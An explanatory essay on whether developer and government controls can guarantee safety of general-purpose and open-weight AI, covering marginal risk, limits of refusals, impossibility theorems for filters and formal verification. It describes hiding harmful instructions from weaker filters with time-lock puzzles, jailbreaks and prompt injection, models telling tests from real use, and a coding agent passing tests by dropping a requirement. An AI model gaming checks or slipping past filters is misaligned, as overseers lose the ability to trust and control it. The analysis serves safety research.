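# Can control guarantee safe AI when the technology is general-purpose and widely available?

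## What would it mean to guarantee that an AI model is safe?

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, most of which its developer did not choose in advance. The same model may draft a contract, translate a letter, explain a diagnosis and write software. Developers train such a model with an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits very large collections of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that developers do not program the resulting abilities by hand and cannot always predict which ones will appear.

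Many of these abilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both programmers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's plan for severe risks from its models, says that the abilities in biology that lead to discoveries and cures can also make a biological weapon easier to build.

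What outsiders can do with an AI model depends largely on how its developer releases it. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers its developer controls, and users can only send it requests. An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

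In this debate, control means limits set by developers or governments on what models will do or who can obtain them. During training, a developer can remove hazardous material from the data and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. At deployment, the developer can filter requests and answers and monitor accounts for abuse. It can restrict access, for instance by releasing a model in stages or reserving riskier functions for users whose identity it has checked. It can protect the weights from theft with encryption, logging and rules that require several people to approve access. Governments can require these measures, or limit which models a company may release and to whom.

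### Three claims that share a word

The strongest guarantee of safety would be that no use of the model will ever cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to foresee every use, including how people with bad intentions might use ordinary answers. No major developer claims this, and a single convincing scam letter written by the model would be enough to disprove it.

A narrower guarantee is a claim that a specified harm will not happen under specified conditions. Its value depends on how precisely the harm and conditions are defined. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about attackers. It distinguishes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from well-funded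 teams with recent PhDs, and it considers harm both through the company's products and through stolen weights. Some researchers hope to prove such guarantees mathematically.

The third and weakest claim is that a safeguard reduces harm, which can be true even if the safeguard fails every day.

Developers' promises are closest to the third claim, though they are often worded like the second. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with a model's help. This standard specifies the harm, the attackers and the routes, but "significantly more likely" is a comparison, and a strong argument can still be wrong. Anthropic expects to meet the standard continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It attaches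 a similar disclaimer to AI systems that might commit sabotage on their own, because such systems may learn to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI commits to deploying a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and to recording the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement may no longer hold.

Bengio and colleagues, writing from outside the companies, reach a similar conclusion. They write that "no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable", and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. They contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, where a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Testing is part of the problem, because results obtained before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish a test from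 real use. Bengio and colleagues think layers of safeguards lower risk, but they find little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, so even that reduction is hard to measure.

An older case shows how far apart the second and third claims can be. Clifford notes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users found ways around the restrictions within 24 hours of release. The reduction was a real benefit, though it doesn't show whether a determined attacker can get through. People who cite the workarounds as evidence that control guarantees nothing are right, but OpenAI had not promised a guarantee.

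### Rare failure, many attempts

Suppose a developer's safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to obtain forbidden help, so that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that every one fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

about 63%. In general, for *n* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, it is $1-(1-p)^n$.

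| Chance of success per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a safeguard is improved to fail a tenth as often, but attempts to get past it rise tenfold, the expected number of successful attempts stays the same. The number of attempts can be large. Bengio and colleagues report that by the start of 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. If only one in a million of them made one malicious attempt a week, there would be about 36,000 attempts a year. At a 0.1% success rate, about 36 would succeed.

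The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict another. Real attempts often violate this assumption, and not always in the same direction. For example, if all 1,000 attackers copy the same trick, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance of at least one success is only 0.1%, but when the trick works, all 1,000 attackers succeed. The average number of successes is still one, the same as when the attempts are independent.

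The fixed 0.1% is also a simplification. Attackers learn from failure, so a tenth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. But a developer that notices a successful attack can repair the weakness or ban the account, making later attempts less likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues plot developer-reported success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. They count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. The rates fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but were still relatively high at the end of that period.

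The assumption fails most completely for models with open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. The 0.1% would then describe, at best, only the first breach.

Success in this calculation means getting past a safeguard, which does not always lead to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, and that use causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. A criminal may get a model to write a deceptive email and still fail to fool the person who receives it. If only one breach in a hundred led to harm, the 63% would shrink to about 1%, without any change to the model. That 1% may be excellent if the harm is a stolen password, but it could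 be far too high if the harm is an engineered pandemic.

### Risk compared with what?

The claim "less harm than otherwise" requires a baseline. Analysts usually use marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a six-step procedure for open-weight models. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place. The analyst next looks for evidence that open-weight models add risk, judges how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the assessment.

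Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at it with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for altered sexual images of real people, which had already harmed victims. Users could fine-tune (further train) an open-weight model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use the result, and many image models ran on a phone or laptop.

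The first verdict, from 2024, depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on no dramatic shift in the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and criminal and state-associated groups that were using AI in their operations. They consider it uncertain which side gains more. The marginal risk of open-weight models therefore needs a new assessment, although this evidence does not show that the risk is now high.

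Good assessments are also scarce. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) still listed the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh risks against the benefits of a release and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

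Any judgement of added risk also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in creating biological or chemical threats with what tools available in 2021 could give them. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed date makes accumulated risk easier to see. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the baseline is instead whatever people can already download, each release may look harmless while the total risk rises. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 10% over the one before would leave it at about 2.6 times its starting level. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are meant to assess both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

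### Control first or resilience first

Social resilience is a society's capacity to avoid, withstand and recover from harm done with AI, whichever model the attacker used. For a company facing deceptive emails, it might mean having staff who recognise them and letting very few people open its most sensitive files. The concept is older than the AI debate and has always been somewhat vague. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves existing structures, and adaptation, which may require changing them. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that the term could become an empty buzzword.

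People who put control first tend to start from harms that any society would struggle to recover from. Clifford raises the possibility that one user with a sufficiently powerful model could cause a catastrophe, in which case developers should perhaps withhold such models until their safeguards are more reliable. For a harm such as a pandemic, recovery is a poor substitute for prevention.

People who put resilience first tend to begin with how widely the technology is spreading. Bernardi and colleagues note that it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given level: GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They argue that as the number of capable developers grows, supervising all of them becomes impractical and undesirable. Even controls that work can hinder legitimate users,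 since a model that withholds knowledge of viruses also withholds it from students and scientists.

Few of the people involved would rely on control or adaptation alone. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to control, and Tse and colleagues make the release decision depend partly on resilience. A model crosses their risk threshold when the exposure it creates outpaces what society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. The disagreement is over which approach to rely on more when the two conflict, for instance when a developer must decide whether to withhold a model that would help both attackers and defenders.

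## Why is it hard for a model to tell harmful uses from legitimate ones?

If a model could refuse attackers and help everyone else, developers would rarely have to choose between withholding it and helping both groups. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that for most kinds of misuse, no model can do this. Kapoor also worked on the marginal-risk procedure.

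Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on its context: who uses it, for what purpose, and together with what else. People who want to misuse a model can leave out any context that would reveal their plan. The model may then receive the same words from an honest user and a dishonest one and, unable to tell them apart, must either help both or refuse both. For most requests, refusing both would block far too much legitimate use, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

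### The same email from two senders

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password or install malicious software. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might say that a project deadline is urgent and ask the reader to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like that every day, and marketing emails often sound similar. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind a link, which the model never receives, so it could be sure of never writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

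This misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix jailbreaks, but a model that never broke a rule would still write the email. It could also help with disinformation without stating anything false, for instance by accurately summarising news stories that a propagandist then frames misleadingly. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the effect of false information.

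Sometimes a request contains hints of bad intent, and a developer can train the model to act on them. Suppose that 100 of every million email requests come from criminals, and that the hints let the model refuse 99% of those while wrongly refusing 1% of the rest. It would refuse 99 criminal requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 100 legitimate requests for each criminal one. People might accept that for a rare and dangerous subject, but probably not for email. The hints in a carefully written phishing request are also likely to be much weaker than this example assumes.

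Larger projects make the problem worse, because a user can divide them into requests that each look innocent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm may then lie only in how the attacker combines the answers. The attacker combines them in separate software, so the model never receives the whole project, and training it to recognise harmful projects does not help much.

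### Content that is harmful whoever asks

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. Sexual material depicting children is harmful regardless of the user's intent, and they think it is important for models to refuse to produce it. They also list memorised copyrighted text as an exception.

Their original list included sexual images of real people made without consent. A footnote explains that they removed this example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all such images or none. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile, and many developers have adopted one, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A model can therefore sensibly refuse some requests without knowing who is asking, provided that refusing honest users does little harm compared with the harm it prevents.

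One can write the comparison as a simple rule. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from malicious users, *H* the average extra harm from answering one of them, and *B* the average benefit of answering an honest user. Refusing everyone does more good than harm when

$$p \times H > (1-p) \times B.$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 for a persuasive email comes from a criminal who would use the answer to do $500 of damage, and each honest user gains $1. The expected harm is 5 cents per request and the expected benefit is almost $1, so the model should answer. Now suppose the request is for detailed instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. The model knows equally little about the user, and one request in 10,000 is again malicious, but answering a malicious request carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 per request, so the model should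 refuse unless honest users gain about that much on average.

Detailed weapons knowledge is therefore a plausible exception, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not list it. They argued in 2024 that information about creating pathogens was readily available on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. In terms of the rule, they thought *H* was small. They added that most questions along the way would concern biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. This point still holds, but the argument that *H* is small has become weaker. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study in which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge, including the kind that people rarely write down. The result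 suggests that a model can offer more than a search engine, though it does not show that a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

It is harder to say how far the exception extends. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get around unjust rules, counts knowledge as "independently dangerous" if someone could take it from a helpful answer and cause harm in a completely different setting. Instructions for making explosives meet this test, but so do ways of exploiting software flaws and defeating locks, which security staff need daily. The test identifies knowledge that could do damage if misused, which gives an idea of *H*, but it leaves out how many honest people need the answer.

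US lawmakers faced a similar choice in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. According to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, the first draft of a bill by Senator Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any information about making bombs on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so the offence depended on context even for bomb-making. A developer can reasonably draw the line more strictly than a legislature, because an innocent person refused by a model can look elsewhere, while one caught by a criminal law can go to prison.

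These exceptions make the disagreement narrower than the essay's title suggests. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of their criticisms compelling, but also gives the opposing argument that people now use generative models so widely that a measure taken during training or release could reduce misuse in many places at once. That argument is strongest where a model can refuse everyone with little loss to legitimate users.

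### Supplying the missing context

When refusing a request would have significant drawbacks, knowing more about the user could help a model decide whether to answer. Wybitul points out that models often infer a person's purpose from the conversation, where an attacker can make up a convincing story. He proposes that developers check facts outside the conversation. A system would sort answers into categories of risk and require an identity check for some and a professional certificate, such as one in biosafety, for others. Someone who divided a harmful project into innocent-looking questions would then need real credentials to get the sensitive parts answered.

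Wybitul estimates that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. But nobody had tested the full scheme when he proposed it, and he acknowledges that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also needs, that researchers in some countries cannot get the relevant certificates, and that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. A certificate also shows only who someone is and what training they have, which is indirect evidence of what they intend. The scheme would hardly help with email, since almost everyone has a legitimate reason to write emails.

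A company that hosts a model also has more to go on than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and consider it far easier to identify a malicious account afterwards, from hundreds of queries and perhaps an actual attack, than to judge each query as it arrives. They think this may be a notable safety advantage of closed models, though in 2024 developers had published too little to show how well such monitoring worked. The extra information comes from the developer's records and the work of human analysts, so it does not support the idea that safety is a property of the model. But it does mean that a developer may be able to recognise misuse that its model cannot.

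Another objection is that language models differ from ordinary computers in ways that matter for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor liken making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things", but a language model, unlike a word processor, can reason about what someone is writing. It can notice inconsistencies in a story, ask what an email is for, or offer a safer version of an answer. It might judge requests much as a careful human assistant would.

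In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model would need a lot of information about its users to tell harmful uses from legitimate ones well, perhaps including extensive access to their personal data. That would violate the security principle of giving each program only the access it needs, and it would create new opportunities to steal the data. This is a good objection to leaving the whole decision to the model, but it is less convincing against modest uses of judgement, such as refusing a user who openly states a criminal purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained refusals create friction for casual attackers, which no word processor does. The comparison with a computer supports the claim that misuse will always remain possible, but it shows little about how much harder a model could make it. Still, if an honest user and a careful criminal have identical conversations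 with a model, it cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons.

### What the theorems on filtering prove

A filter, or guard, is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Several mathematical results concern cases where a filter has the entire text and still cannot classify it, which is a different problem from missing information about the user.

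One group of results comes from the theory of what computers can decide. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) uses Rice's theorem to show that no filter can reliably detect every harmful program a model might write, because no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is harmful. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail is fully robust against adversarial prompts.

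Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. They define a perfect guard as one that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, and prove that one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could classify a text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then checking whether the guard blocks it. A perfect guard exists for a ban on a fixed list of phrases, but not for a ban on programs that do damage when someone runs them. Any guard for the ban on harmful programs will misjudge infinitely many texts.

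A guard could misjudge infinitely many texts and still make very few mistakes in practice, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a billion but only one in every billion whole numbers is one of them. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error and does not show that guardrails are ineffective. Perfect guards also remain possible in some restricted cases, such as when the output length is limited.

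Even where a perfect filter exists in principle, it may take too long to run. Developers want filters to use less computing power and run faster than the model they protect, since a filter as large as the model would add much delay and expense. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference between filter and model, provided that time-lock puzzles exist.

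A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known version starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

The puzzle's creator chose *n* as the product of two primes and can use them as a shortcut. Take *n* = 77, which is 7 × 11, with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Without the primes, a solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. When *n* has hundreds of digits and *t* is in the billions, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no one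 without the primes can speed up the squaring much, even with many computers working in parallel.

In the theorem, the attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and conceals the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model runs for long enough to open the puzzle. A much faster filter does not, and Ball and colleagues prove that it cannot even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They also prove related results for more powerful filters, under different assumptions:

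| What the filter checks | How powerful the filter may be | Link between attacker and model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Any feasible running time | A shared secret key | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any feasible running time | A public key belonging to the model | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | Any feasible running time, even longer than the model's | The model itself hides the harm | Time-lock puzzles exist |

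A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind, so doubting them is a weak objection to the theorems. The theorem about filtering answers also requires harm that takes more computation to detect than the filter can perform, so it does not apply to harm that a filter can easily recognise.

### Why practical filters can still help

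The theorems show that models exist for which filtering fails, but not that it fails for every model. Ball and colleagues built their model for the purpose, with a special procedure for finding and opening hidden puzzles, and admitted in 2025 that its behaviour might be contrived. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), defends the approach on the grounds that an outside filter without access to a model's internals ought to work for any model. A follow-up study, described in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), adds some practical support, as researchers used a much simpler disguise to get forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial systems.

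Knowing that a filter can be bypassed does not tell us how many people will bypass it. The first theorem concerns an attacker who deliberately constructs a special prompt, but a filter may also face many people who simply ask for something forbidden. A filter that stops nearly all of them reduces harm even if it cannot stop an expert. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports measurements consistent with this distinction. The rate of harmful output from several models did not fall to zero in tests with increasingly strong filters. The study identified harm by keywords, which can count harmless answers and miss harmful ones, so its exact rates matter less than the finding that something always got through.

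The largest version of Meta's filter, Llama Guard, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts depends on such a gap. They argue that developers should spend at least as much computing power on safety as on capability, and should also inspect the model's internals. The theorem on prompts would not apply to a large enough filter, but the theorems about secret keys and hidden harm in answers still would.

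They also conclude that a system's judgement cannot be separate from its intelligence, so the model itself would have to recognise harmful requests. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the main defences should be outside the model, because the two arguments concern different things that an attacker can hide. If the attacker hides an instruction, a model that can decode it can also refuse it, while an outside filter might be too weak to decode it. If the attacker hides a purpose and asks only for an ordinary email, the prompt contains nothing to decode, and even a model with excellent judgement is no better able than a filter to recognise the harm.

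### A model with goals of its own

The context argument applies when the danger comes from a user who conceals something. A model that pursued harmful goals of its own would be dangerous even with an honest user, and critics reasonably call that danger a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their 2024 essay mainly to misuse and said that the argument applied less strongly to other failures. In 2025 they called catastrophic harm from models with harmful goals a speculative risk and argued that the primary defence against it also lies outside the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their view that people can keep the risks in check by controlling AI systems without also giving them the right goals. However large the danger is, the reason for looking outside the model is weaker here. Narayanan and Kapoor's central point was that a phishing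 email looks the same whoever asks for it, but when a model causes harm by itself, there is no hidden user purpose to detect.

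## Can safety be proved mathematically?

Some researchers hope to contain even a model with harmful goals by proving that it cannot cause specified kinds of damage. They build on formal verification, in which engineers specify in a formal language what a program must do, then prove that it does so for every input their assumptions allow. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter for harmful programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with a proof in mind. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* objects to popular accounts that treat a similar theorem as proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

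### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The case for proof starts from the weakness of testing. Testers who find a harmful answer have shown that a model is unsafe, but testers who find none have not shown that it is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide a similar kind of assurance, which would have three parts:

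- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Specification:** a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks the system against the other two and produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, so no ordinary testing qualifies.

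The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so the AI system can remain a black box. This is useful because nobody can verify a large model directly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too big for existing verification tools.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only path to controlling very capable AI. However intelligent a system is, it cannot do what is provably impossible, and a simple program can check a proof that took enormous effort to find. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to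 violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a system that nobody can prove safe, but it does not show that people can find a proof when one exists or that the axioms describe the real world.

### A proof about a water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a tank that holds 100 litres. The specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the world model, water enters only through a valve, which delivers exactly the permitted amount. People may draw off as much as they like, and a gauge shows the level to within 2 litres. Once a minute the AI system asks to add some water, and the verifier opens the valve only if

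$$\text{gauge reading} + 2 + \text{amount requested} \le 100.$$

When the gauge shows 91 litres, the verifier permits 6 more litres but refuses 10.

The proof has two cases. If the verifier refuses, no water enters, so the level cannot rise. If it agrees, the true level is at most 2 litres above the reading, so the added water cannot bring it above 100. A tank that starts any minute at or below 100 litres therefore ends that minute at or below 100 litres, so it never overflows. The proof holds even if the AI system is trying to cause a flood, provided it cannot tamper with the gauge, valve or verifier. Nobody has to predict how much water people will use, because the model allows for every possible amount. Researchers call this a sound over-approximation.

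A system can fail even when the proof of its safety is valid. If the world model doesn't account for rain getting in through an open lid, the tank may overflow. The specification may also leave out something important. A system that never adds any water satisfies it perfectly, but the tank runs dry. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that passed every test after making a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store data.

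### What fails with a general assistant

For a general assistant that answers strangers, rather than a tank, the specification might be "never give harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues use almost this example to show how hard specification can be. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises for the substitute may depart from what they intended. They could instead forbid advice that the assistant believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to tell what it believes.

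Even if people agreed on a definition of harm, the world model would fail. The tank's model could assume that people might draw off any amount, because no amount would cause a flood. An equally cautious model of strangers would have to assume that someone might attach malicious software to any email the assistant writes, since a criminal's request may look just like an honest one. Hardly any email would pass under that model, so the only assistant anyone could certify would be nearly useless. If the model assumed honest users, the assistant could pass, but its certificate would not cover misuse by criminals.

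Proponents largely accept this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the 2024 paper by one of its co-authors, concedes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally defined. It recommends fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and suggests that many narrow systems could together cover many applications. A reader commenting on the defence asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The question matters because the approach is also meant for AI systems able to exploit the psychology of the people they talk to.

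Narrow tasks also make it easier to contain a hostile system. Such a system might hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a second proof, showing that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so it could influence the world through at most one bit of information. This defence would not work for a request to write an email, which has many acceptable answers.

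### Biology and probability

Critics also doubt that anyone can model biology well enough to prove safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model doesn't solve the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

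*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that scientists could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. They could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus's sequence if any pair might let it in. This test is an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one that is still beyond current abilities. But showing that a virus cannot enter human cells would not show that its sequence is safe for humans. The sequence could, for instance, encode a poison that does its damage without entering a cell in this way.

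Another reply is that a guarantee need not promise zero risk. A verifier might prove that the chance of a violation is at most 1%, for example. Dalrymple and colleagues show how uncertainty about the world model enters such a limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

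$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The tank's verifier makes 525,600 decisions a year. If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the proof guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without overflow. At one in a billion, that chance rises to about 99.95%. The real odds may be better, because a wrong model does not always cause an overflow.

Engineers can estimate *ε* for a gauge from records of how often similar gauges fail. Nobody has a comparable figure for strangers using an assistant. A rate measured among ordinary users would not apply to attackers, who look for the cases the model gets wrong. Proponents also recommend a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. That could work well for a power grid, but the developer of an assistant rarely sees what happens to an email after a user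 copies it.

### Cheaper proofs, harder specifications

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described verifying even relatively simple properties of software as a heavy burden. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics articles with new results, on which its models had worked for an average of three hours each. Later that month, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

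One smaller project makes it easier to see what such proofs cover. Lean (2026), the project behind a language for writing both programs and proofs, describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib into Lean. The AI then proved that, for any data and any compression setting,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data},$$

as long as the output limit is large enough to hold the data. No amount of testing could establish this for every possible file. Yet a pair of programs that simply returned the data unchanged would also satisfy the equation, without compressing anything. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which checks things the theorem leaves out.

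The proof also depends on software that it does not cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified library with huge numbers of generated inputs. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026). The test did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Even the proof checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a since-repaired bug in Lean to make it accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean has several independently written checkers, and a bogus proof is much less likely to pass all of them.

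As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report this in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on experience at a company that sells verification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write specifications, starts from the same premise. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that this difficulty persists because a machine can check a proof against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. No algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing when translating it into formal language, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, and ordinary writing about harm is far more ambiguous than mathematics.

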